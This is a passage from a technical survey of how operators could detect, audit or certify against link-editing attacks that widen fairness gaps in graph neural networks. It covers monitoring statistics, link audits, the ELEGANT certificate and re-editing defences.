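Accuracy depends on the number of errors, not on whom they affect, and G-FairAttack also limits the change in the surrogate's prediction loss. Zhang and colleagues report results for 12 GCN victims, four GAT victims and four GraphSAGE victims from their first set of GraphSAGE tests. ΔDP rose by more than one point in 14 of these 20 cases. The table counts the cases in which average accuracy or AUC fell enough to trigger an alarm.

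| Alarm if accuracy or AUC falls by more than | Cases that trigger it | Of these, cases where ΔDP rose by more than 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5 | 2 |
| 2 points | 3 | 2 |
| 3 points | 1 | 0 |

Even the strictest alarm would miss 12 of the 14 attacks that widened the gap by more than a point. It would go off five times, three of them for models that use EDITS, which reprocesses the edited graph and can lower accuracy whether or not the gap widens.

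A threshold of one point would also cause many false alarms, because accuracy varies by chance from one batch of people to the next. With accuracy $a$ and $n$ labelled people, the standard error is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$, which is 2.3 points for the Facebook test set, 1.1 for Pokec and 0.5 for Credit. An operator who wants false alarms in about 2 percent of checks has to set the threshold at twice the standard error, which is 4.5, 2.1 and 1.0 points respectively.

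The Pokec attack that widened the fairness gap by 3.6 points lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, so an alarm triggered by a 2.1-point drop in accuracy would go off in about 10 percent of batches. On Credit, accuracy for EDITS fell by 1.1 points while ΔDP rose by less than 0.1, so an alarm triggered by a one-point drop would probably go off.

Retraining adds further variation. In *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* (2026), the expected difference in accuracy between two GCN runs with different random seeds is 1.6 points on CiteSeer, a citation network. Repeating a run with the same seed on another machine changed accuracy by 0.9 points on average and by at most 3.8. The variation was smaller on the five larger graphs in *Learning Pseudo-Riemannian Manifolds for Heterophilic Graphs via Graph Signature* (2026), where test scores had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.5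 points across seeds and 0.6 to 1.0 across data splits. An operator who compares accuracy before and after retraining has to allow for these differences, which are about as large as the accuracy losses from most of the attacks.

### Measuring the gap itself

An operator who knows people's groups can calculate ΔDP as soon as the model has scored them. If the groups have $n_0$ and $n_1$ members and positive prediction rates $p_0$ and $p_1$, the standard error of the signed gap is

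$$\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}}$$

If each group has 157 of the Facebook test accounts and 90 percent of predictions are positive, the standard error of the difference in positive prediction rates between the groups is 3.4 percentage points. With the split of 100 and 214 estimated earlier, it is 3.6 points.

Because ΔDP is the absolute value of the gap, random variation pushes it upwards. A model with no underlying gap would have an average ΔDP of 2.7 points in samples of 157 per group. The signed gap is better to monitor because it averages zero for such a model and also shows when the disadvantage moves from one group to the other.

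To detect a change of size $\delta$, the operator needs roughly this many people in each group:

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

The value 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change. For $p = 0.9$ and a change of 1.5 points, about what G-FairAttack achieved against the plain GAT, $n$ is about 6,300. The number grows quickly as the change gets smaller or the positive rate gets closer to one half:

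| Change in the gap | People per group, 90% predicted positive | People per group, 50% predicted positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 6,300 | 17,400 |
| 4 points | 880 | 2,450 |
| 10 points | 140 | 390 |

These figures apply if the operator knows the normal gap exactly. If the operator must estimate it from an earlier batch of different people, each batch needs twice as many people, or about 12,600 per group for the 1.5-point change.

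The Pokec test set is too small for this test to be reliable. About 63 percent of users in that sample belong to the larger region, according to *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*. If half the predictions are positive, the standard error of the gap is 2.4 points, so the operator would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting the 3.6-point rise. A national bank or a large social network has data on enough people to detect a change of that size.

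ΔEO takes longer to measure because it needs true labels, and it is less precise because it covers only people whose true label is positive. The Facebook test set has an estimated 74 such people in one group and 173 in the other. With 90 percent of them predicted positive, the standard error of ΔEO is 4.2 percentage points.

If group membership is unknown, the operator could estimate it, but errors in the estimate make the measured gap smaller. Suppose the groups are equal in size and the estimate is wrong for 10 percent of people in each, regardless of their predictions. The measured gap is then 80 percent of the true one, and the number of people needed rises from 6,300 to about 9,800 per group. If the estimate uses links, it should use an old copy of them, because an attacker's edits could otherwise distort the estimated groups as well as the predictions.

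The operator also has to monitor fairness for the right groups. Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, warn that their attack may go unnoticed if nobody monitors fairness for the group it targets. They poison the training data of tabular classifiers by adding examples whose labels match the group they belong to, and try to preserve overall accuracy. The same argument applies to edited links in a graph, where an operator who checks only for a gap between men and women could miss an attack that widens the gap between regions.

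Checking more attributes causes more false alarms. With ten independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40 percent. Tightening each test to 0.5 percent brings that chance back to about 5 percent, but raises the number of people needed to detect the 1.5-point change from 6,300 to about 10,700 per group.

### How much clean models differ

A change in the gap after retraining may come from the random seed rather than an attack. If the gap has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across seeds and roughly follows a bell curve, two independently trained models differ by $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ on average. For the plain GAT on Facebook, Zhang and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 1.34 points, so two clean models would differ by 1.5 points on average, which is as much as G-FairAttack raised the gap. For the plain GCN on Credit, the average difference is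 2.1 points, while the attack raised the gap by only 0.3. These standard deviations are rough because each comes from three seeds.

Changing the architecture can have a larger effect on fairness. On a graph of 403 basketball players, *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* reports a ΔDP of 11.3 points for a GCN and 4.3 for a GAT, with accuracies of 61.3 and 61.5 percent. The standard deviations, 8.2 and 2.5 points, were calculated across five different subsets of the players, so they include differences between players as well as between models. With 60 to 80 players in a subset and about 40 percent of predictions positive, a model with no underlying gap would still show an average ΔDP of 10 or 11 points. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that GAT is fairer. Still, a bank that switched architectures could easily see a change this large in a small sample.

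*Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) finds that the choice of fairness method generally has the strongest influence on results, and that on synthetic graphs the rule for when to stop training is crucial for the fairness metrics. Accuracy hardly varied with the method on the Credit dataset, where a plain GCN, FairGNN, NIFTY and FairSIN all scored between 78.2 and 78.6 percent. A bank that monitored only accuracy might not notice if someone replaced its fairness-aware model with a plain one.

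An operator can avoid most of this variation by measuring a new baseline whenever the model changes and comparing only results from the same trained model.

### Scoring the same people on old links

The most direct test for an evasion attack is to run the current model twice on the same people and attributes, once with the current links and once with a trusted earlier copy of the links. Any difference in the predictions is then due to the links. GraphSAGE samples neighbours at random, so both runs need to use either the same random choices or all the neighbours. Retraining on the old links is less reliable because the CiteSeer results show that even runs with the same seed can differ.

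This comparison needs fewer people because most of them get the same prediction twice and add nothing to the estimated change. When the two batches contain different people, everyone adds random variation, including those whom the attack does not affect. Let $u$ be the share of a group whose prediction goes from negative to positive, and $d$ the share whose prediction goes the other way. The group's positive rate changes by $u-d$, with a variance per person of

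$$u + d - (u-d)^2$$

Suppose the operator scores the same people twice, 2 percent of predictions change in each group, and the gap moves by 1.5 points, half of it from each group. The variance of the change per person is about 0.02, compared with 0.09 for predictions in a single batch where 90 percent are positive. Detecting the change in the gap then takes about 1,400 people per group, whereas comparing two batches of different people takes 12,600 per group in each batch. If the operator scores everyone, the measured change has no sampling error.

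The operator still has to judge whether ordinary changes to the graph could explain the result. In the example of 1,000 people, ten predictions in group 0 become positive and ten in group 1 become negative. If the direction of a change were unrelated to group, the chance of all ten positive changes falling in group 0 would be 1 in 184,756. The actual evidence would be weaker than this figure suggests, because one edited link can change the predictions of several neighbours, who often belong to the same group. The operator could compare the result with those from earlier months to see how lopsided ordinary changes tend to be.

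The method requires a copy from before the attack. If the operator replaces that copy every night, an attacker can stay below the threshold by making edits slowly. Spread over a year, the 2,005 edits in the Credit attack come to five or six a day. Keeping several copies of different ages would help, but more legitimate changes build up over a longer period. People who joined after the operator made the copy have no old links to compare. Without group data, the operator can see which predictions changed but not whether one group lost more than the other.

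### Auditing the links

For some graphs, an operator can check every link. A bank could recalculate the similarity-based links in the Credit graph and compare them with the stored graph. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* builds its German credit graph in a similar way, linking each person to the ten others with the most similar attributes. Recalculation would expose every direct edit to such a graph, including all 2,005 in the Credit attack. It would not expose changes to the underlying records, but those would also alter the customers' attributes.

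No formula determines who is friends with whom, so the operator has to look for unusual patterns. Link counts are the simplest to check, but an attack spread across many accounts barely changes them. If all 2,005 edits on Credit added links, the average customer would go from 13.4 links to 13.5. An attack through a few hijacked accounts is easier to spot. Making 2,055 changes on Pokec through 100 accounts would require about 21 changes per account, while the average user has about 11 links.

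Checking link types can reveal more. Zhang and colleagues argue that G-FairAttack is much harder to defend against than FA-GNN because its mix of link types varies from graph to graph. On Pokec, however, that mix would be conspicuous. Only 4.2 percent of the links in this sample (about 1,700 of 41,100) join different regions, compared with 48 percent of the links that G-FairAttack flipped. This high share suggests that most flips added links. If every flip added a link, the attack would increase the number of links between regions by nearly 60 percent, to about 2,700. FA-GNN, which adds only links between groups, would more than double the number, to about 3,800.

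Counting links between regions requires no true labels, and normal growth of the network is unlikely to produce such a sudden jump. An attacker who expected this audit could try to avoid detection by editing only links within regions. That would rule out about half of the edits that G-FairAttack chose, and it is not known how much damage edits within regions alone could do. The audit would also work less well where links between groups are already common, because adding more would change their share of all links much less.

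Edit logs can help with both kinds of attack. If the log records who changed each link and when, the operator can search the stored graph for links with no matching entry. This would catch someone who edits the database directly, unless that person can also alter the log. Edits made through a hijacked account have valid entries, so the operator would have to look for other signs, such as a burst of new friendships after years of inactivity. These audits don't limit the damage from edits they miss, which is what certificates are meant to do.

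### Monitoring without labels or groups

Monitoring the share of positive predictions requires neither true labels nor group data, but it is a poor check for this attack. In the example of 1,000 people, the share is 38 percent both before and after the attack because gains in one group offset losses in the other. Tracking the distribution of people's attributes would not help either, since the attacker changes only links.

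Mougan Navarro proposes monitoring feature attributions, which divide a prediction into the contributions of the model's inputs. To detect change over time, the operator trains a second classifier to tell attributions on new data from those on the training data. If this classifier does better than chance, the model has started to use its inputs differently. This test requires neither true labels nor group membership. A related test does need group membership, because it trains a classifier to predict which of two groups each set of attributions comes from. An AUC well above 50 percent is evidence that the model treats the groups differently.

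These methods are for tabular data, and Mougan Navarro lists other kinds of data among the limitations. A version for GNNs would have to include the contributions of neighbours' attributes, which change when links do. It might still be too weak to detect a small attack. If an attack gave 2 percent of people attributions unlike any in the old data and left the rest indistinguishable from before, even an ideal classifier would have an AUC of only 51 percent. A real classifier could easily reach that by chance in a batch of 2,000 people. Scoring the same people with the old links would directly show which predictions changed.

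### Evidence from deployed systems

The experiments above all used benchmark datasets that researchers edited themselves. Zhang and colleagues describe hijacked accounts and weak database controls as ways an attack could happen, not as reported incidents. The claim that these attacks are difficult to detect therefore rests on experiments and argument. The experiments support it for alarms on accuracy and AUC, but they did not test whether an operator could detect an attack by comparing predictions with those on an older graph, recalculating links or counting links between groups. A lack of reported incidents would not show how common such attacks are, because an operator who never measures the fairness gap would have little reason to suspect one.

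## Certified limits and other defences

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can push a model's bias above a stated threshold. Unlike an audit or experiment, it covers even attacks that nobody has thought of yet. As of December 2026, ELEGANT appears to be the only published method that certifies the fairness of a trained GNN against changes to its input, but its proofs cover very few edits. On the Credit graph, it certified fairness against at most eight edge flips, while G-FairAttack used 2,005.

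*Certified Defense on the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces ELEGANT, which is designed to work with any trained GNN. Three of the four researchers also worked on G-FairAttack, and Dong was the lead author of EDITS. The method was published at the KDD conference in August 2026.

### From a fairness gap to a vote

ELEGANT assumes an attacker who knows everything about the model but can change only the attributes and links of certain test nodes. The operator has to specify these vulnerable nodes in advance.

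Earlier certificates for GNNs prove that one node's predicted label will not change. To certify a fairness gap (ΔDP or ΔEO) instead, Dong and colleagues first convert it to a binary indicator, which equals 1 if the gap among the test nodes is below a threshold $\eta$ and 0 otherwise.

They then apply randomized smoothing, which runs a classifier on many noisy copies of its input and takes the most common answer. A small change to the input barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority. *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (2020), which supplies ELEGANT's algorithm for links, lists two advantages of smoothing: it scales to large networks and works with any underlying classifier.

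For attributes, ELEGANT adds random numbers to the vulnerable nodes' values, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose the indicator equals 1 for a share $p$ of the noisy copies, and $p$ is above one half. The majority then stays the same for any change to the attributes of size up to

$$\epsilon_X = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(1-p)\big) = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

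where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a 90 percent vote, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all vulnerable nodes. An attacker could therefore change one value by 0.64, or 100 values by 0.064 each.

Links are either present or absent, so they need different noise. ELEGANT flips each possible link of a vulnerable node with probability $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is above 0.5, and repeats the attribute vote for each link pattern this produces. The graph passes if more than half of the link patterns pass their attribute vote. The link budget $\epsilon_A$ is the largest number of link flips that cannot overturn this second vote. The attribute budget is the smallest radius across the link patterns, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker uses both budgets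 at once.

The noisy runs also produce the final predictions. ELEGANT collects the predictions from link patterns that passed and outputs the set with the smallest bias. If each of $m$ independent sets has less than an even chance of exceeding $\eta$, the chance that all of them do is below $0.5^m$, or less than 1 in 1,000 for ten sets. An operator who certifies ΔDP could also measure the gap in the chosen predictions directly, since that requires no true labels. The certificate adds a guarantee in advance that an attack within the budget will not prevent ELEGANT from finding acceptable predictions. However, the random noise may change the result for a person near the threshold.

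### What a limited number of samples can prove

ELEGANT estimates the votes from a sample because the model can't be run on every possible noisy copy. Dong and colleagues drew 200 link patterns and 150 sets of attribute noise, for a total of 30,000 model runs. Because a sample can overstate the true vote share by chance, ELEGANT replaces the observed share with a lower confidence bound from a beta distribution. It abstains if it cannot show that the true share is above one half.

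If 135 of 150 noisy copies pass, the observed share is 90 percent. At 70 percent confidence, the lower bound on the true share is 88.9 percent, which reduces the radius in the example from 0.64 to 0.61. At 95 percent confidence, the bound is 85.7 percent and the radius is 0.53.

Dong and colleagues used 70 percent confidence, partly because trends are clearer at that level when there are few samples. But a bound that may be wrong 30 percent of the time is weak support for a guarantee. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020) used 95 percent confidence and 10,000 runs to certify individual predictions.

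The number of samples also limits the budget. Even if all 150 copies pass, the passing share is only known to be at least 99.2 percent, at 70 percent confidence. This gives a radius of $2.4\sigma$, or 1.2 when $\sigma = 0.5$. That is consistent with the results on the German credit graph, where some test sets had a radius above 1 at this noise level and none had a radius above 5.

In theory, the attribute budget is the smallest radius across all possible link patterns, but ELEGANT computes it from only the 200 patterns it samples. A rarer pattern missing from the sample could have a smaller radius, so the reported budget is an estimate.

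### Why the link budget is so small

Suppose an attacker adds one link, and the indicator fails only on noisy copies that contain it. On the clean graph, the noise creates this link with probability $1-\beta$. On the attacked graph, the noise keeps it with probability $\beta$. The share of failures can therefore grow by a factor of $\beta/(1-\beta)$, which is 9 when $\beta = 0.9$. A 95 percent vote could fall to 55 percent and still pass, but a 94 percent vote could fall to 46 percent and no longer pass.

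The same worst-case reasoning gives the vote needed to certify larger numbers of flips:

| $\beta$ | 1 flip | 2 flips | 4 flips | 8 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 94.4% | 99.4% | 99.99% | 99.99999% |
| 0.6 | 66.7% | 70.0% | 79.6% | 86.8% |

If all 200 sampled link patterns pass, the vote is at least 99.4 percent with 70 percent confidence, which is just enough to certify two flips at $\beta = 0.9$. Dong and colleagues' results for a GCN on Credit match this limit. Their largest certified budget was two flips at $\beta = 0.8$ or $0.9$, three or four at $0.7$, and five to eight at $0.6$.

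Lowering $\beta$ raises the budget by adding more noise. Dong and colleagues' version of Credit has 1.4 million links, about 96 per customer. At $\beta = 0.6$, the noise as they define it would remove about 38 of a vulnerable customer's links and add about 12,000 random ones. The prediction for that customer would then depend very little on their real links. Overall test accuracy can still stay steady because most people are not in the vulnerable set.

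Real graphs have far more missing links than existing ones, so *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* uses a probability of 0.001 for adding a link and 0.4 for deleting one. On a graph the size of Credit, that would add only about 30 links per person. Dong and colleagues chose noise that does not depend on the graph, so an operator can generate it in advance and combine the two certificates more easily.

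The attack on Credit used at least 250 times the largest certified link budget. Certifying 2,000 flips is possible in principle, with $\beta = 0.51$ and a vote of about 96 percent. But the noise would then flip 49 percent of all possible links of the vulnerable nodes, leaving so little trace of the real ones that the certificate would amount to ignoring those nodes' links.

### Certification rates and accuracy

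Dong and colleagues tested ELEGANT on German, Credit and the Bail graph of criminal defendants, and later on two Pokec samples. The main experiments used GraphSAGE, GCN and jumping knowledge networks (JK), which combine the outputs of several layers. The table compares each plain model with its ELEGANT version. The certification rate is the share of test sets for which ELEGANT did not abstain.

| Graph | GNN | Accuracy | ΔDP | Certification rate |
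|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | GraphSAGE | 67.3 → 71.0 | 50.6 → 16.3 | 98.7% |
| German | GCN | 59.6 → 58.2 | 37.4 → 3.5 | 96.3% |
| German | JK | 63.3 → 62.3 | 41.2 → 22.4 | 97.0% |
| Bail | GraphSAGE | 89.8 → 89.9 | 9.4 → 6.4 | 94.3% |
| Bail | GCN | 90.5 → 89.6 | 10.1 → 9.6 | 96.0% |
| Bail | JK | 91.9 → 89.3 | 10.1 → 6.3 | 89.5% |
| Credit | GraphSAGE | 75.9 → 73.4 | 13.0 → 8.9 | 94.3% |
| Credit | GCN | 65.8 → 65.2 | 11.1 → 7.3 | 92.7% |
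| Credit | JK | 76.6 → 77.7 | 9.2 → 3.4 | 99.3% |

Two other designs, APPNP and GCNII, had certification rates of 87 to 99 percent on the same graphs. On Pokec, the three main designs had rates of 87.5 to 94 percent. Accuracy fell by at most 2.6 points. Certification took four to ten times as long as training and running a plain model once.

None of these experiments included GAT. The proof does not depend on the architecture, so an operator could apply ELEGANT to a GAT, but the resulting certification rate and budgets are unknown.

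The high rates do not necessarily mean large budgets. At $\beta = 0.9$, a test set with a 60 percent vote could count as certified with a link budget of zero. The test sets also overlap heavily, because each is a random 90 percent of the same people. ELEGANT can be added to a finished model, but Dong and colleagues trained their models with a little noise because this increased the budgets. A model trained without noise might get smaller budgets.

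ΔDP fell in every case, partly because ELEGANT picks the least biased of many noisy outputs. The certificate covers only the measure the operator selects. When ELEGANT certified ΔDP for GraphSAGE, ΔEO rose from 3.7 to 7.0 points on Bail and from 5.6 to 7.2 on Credit.

### The threshold and the vulnerable nodes

In the main experiments, the threshold $\eta$ was 25 percent above the plain model's gap. GraphSAGE had a gap of 50.6 points on German, so ELEGANT certified only that the gap would stay below about 63 points. Under the same rule, a fairness-aware GNN with a gap of 2 points would get a threshold of 2.5 points. Dong and colleagues note that such low thresholds are hard to meet once noise is added, so the fairest models are the most difficult to certify.

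A further experiment attacked four models on German with one, two, four and eight added links, together with increasingly large attribute changes. ELEGANT's budgets covered the first three attacks but not the last, and its version of GCN had the lowest ΔEO under all four. The test was easy, because even the unprotected GCN would have stayed below the threshold, which was set 50 percent above that model's gap. The gap was about 35 points in the other experiments, so the threshold would have been about 52, and the unprotected GCN reached only 45.7 points under the largest attack. The added links came from FA-GNN, not from an optimized search such as G-FairAttack.

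Even a large link budget would not cover edits outside the vulnerable set. Dong and colleagues treated 5 percent of nodes as vulnerable on German and 1 percent on the other graphs. At 1 percent, about 98 percent of all possible links join two nodes outside that set, and G-FairAttack can flip any of them. Assuming that only a small set is vulnerable is more reasonable when an operator knows which accounts are easy to hijack, such as inactive ones. Treating every node as vulnerable would cover the remaining links, but the noise would then overwhelm the whole graph.

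ELEGANT also requires each person's group membership, and computing ΔEO requires true labels. In the attack experiment, Dong and colleagues used a plain GCN's predicted labels to choose the final output. That GCN was only about 58 percent accurate, so the chosen output could have a small fairness gap on the predicted labels but a large one on the true labels.

### Editing the graph again

Other defences are designed to undo or dilute the attacker's edits, but they come with no proven guarantee. Zhang and colleagues consider EDITS promising because it edits the graph again after an attack, which may reverse some of the attacker's flips.

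In the evasion tests, EDITS cancelled the simpler attacks but not G-FairAttack on Pokec, and it sometimes reduced accuracy on other graphs. On German, it did much worse when the attack came before training, and G-FairAttack raised the fairness gap of a retrained GraphSAGE model from 12.7 to 20.4 points.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a stricter debiasing threshold would make EDITS turn different attacked graphs into nearly the same graph, but would also lower accuracy more. They do not measure this trade-off in their main evasion results, which use one threshold per graph, from 0.0001 on Facebook to 0.3 on Pokec. A threshold strict enough to erase any attack would probably also erase genuine new links.

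These tests may also overstate the protection, because G-FairAttack's surrogate does not include the EDITS step. An attacker who expected EDITS could run promising graph changes through it and keep those that still widened the fairness gap, though this would take much more computation. *AGNNCert* (2025) warns that such adaptive attacks soon break defences supported only by experiments.

Another defence, which takes less computation, is to delete random DD and EE links, since adding these can widen the gap according to FA-GNN's theory. Zhang and colleagues say this cannot stop G-FairAttack, which uses all four link types. It might still weaken the attack, because DD and EE links made up 77 percent of its flips on Credit, 57 percent on Facebook and 50 percent on Pokec. But random deletion removes genuine links at the same rate as false ones and cannot restore links that the attacker removed.

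An operator could defend against FA-GNN on Pokec by deleting every link between regions, which would require no true labels. This would remove all 2,055 of the attack's links, along with about 1,700 genuine ones, or 4 percent of the graph. It would leave about half of G-FairAttack's flips in place. Losing the genuine links could also widen the fairness gap, since Sun and colleagues found that adding links between regions narrowed it.

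Zhang and colleagues' third suggestion, which they don't report testing, is to reverse the attack's optimization and search for edge flips that minimize bias. An operator could run this search on the deployed model, whereas the attacker has to use a surrogate. But the formula retrains the surrogate on the edited graph, so an operator facing an evasion attack would have to adapt it by keeping the parameters fixed. The printed formula also limits how far the prediction loss may fall instead of how far it may rise, presumably by mistake. Even a successful search might reduce the measured gap without removing the attacker's links. Some people could then still get wrong predictions, because the new edits would offset those errors in the gap without correcting them.

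### Defences with other aims

In 2022, Hussain and colleagues wrote that designing GNNs whose fairness survives attacks was a pressing concern. Most later work addresses only part of that problem. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) weakens the links most likely to carry group information. Its experiments compare the method's fairness and accuracy with those of other models on five datasets, but they do not show how it would perform under attack. *Debiasing Graph Representation Learning based on Information Bottleneck* (2024) reports a robustness score, but this is the share of predictions that change after small random changes to attributes, whereas an attacker would search for the most damaging changes.

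Defences that protect accuracy usually target links that seem out of place. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes GNNGuard, which gives less weight to links between dissimilar nodes, and Pro-GNN, which learns a cleaner graph and the model together. *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) trains a separate network to clean the graph before classification. These methods might remove some links added by a fairness attack, but they could also remove more of one group's genuine links than the other's.

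Defences may also protect some nodes less well than others. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* that, after a poisoning attack, existing defences left nodes with few links less accurately classified than well-connected ones. The bias in their title refers to this difference, not to demographic groups. But if one demographic group has fewer links on average, such a defence could leave that group more exposed.

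Some recent certificates have different aims. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) certifies predictions against changes to the training data. In *GUIC* (Wang, Liu and Zhang), "certified" refers to removing the influence of selected data from a trained model while keeping individual fairness.

Certificates for individual predictions could still limit a fairness attack. *AGNNCert* covers changes to links, nodes and attributes, and its certificates are deterministic, so they involve no sampling error. If a certificate proves that a person's prediction survives any attack within a budget, only people without certificates can contribute to a change in the gap. The signed gap can then rise by at most

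$$u_0 + v_1$$

where $u_0$ is the share of group 0 with a negative prediction and no certificate, and $v_1$ is the share of group 1 with a positive prediction and no certificate. If these shares are 4 and 3 percent, no attack within the budget can raise the gap by more than 7 points. The real limit may be lower, because one set of edits might not be able to change all of those predictions. This approach does not require the operator to choose a threshold in advance, and group membership matters only for the final sum. Its value would depend on how many people still had certificates at a budget of thousands of flips.
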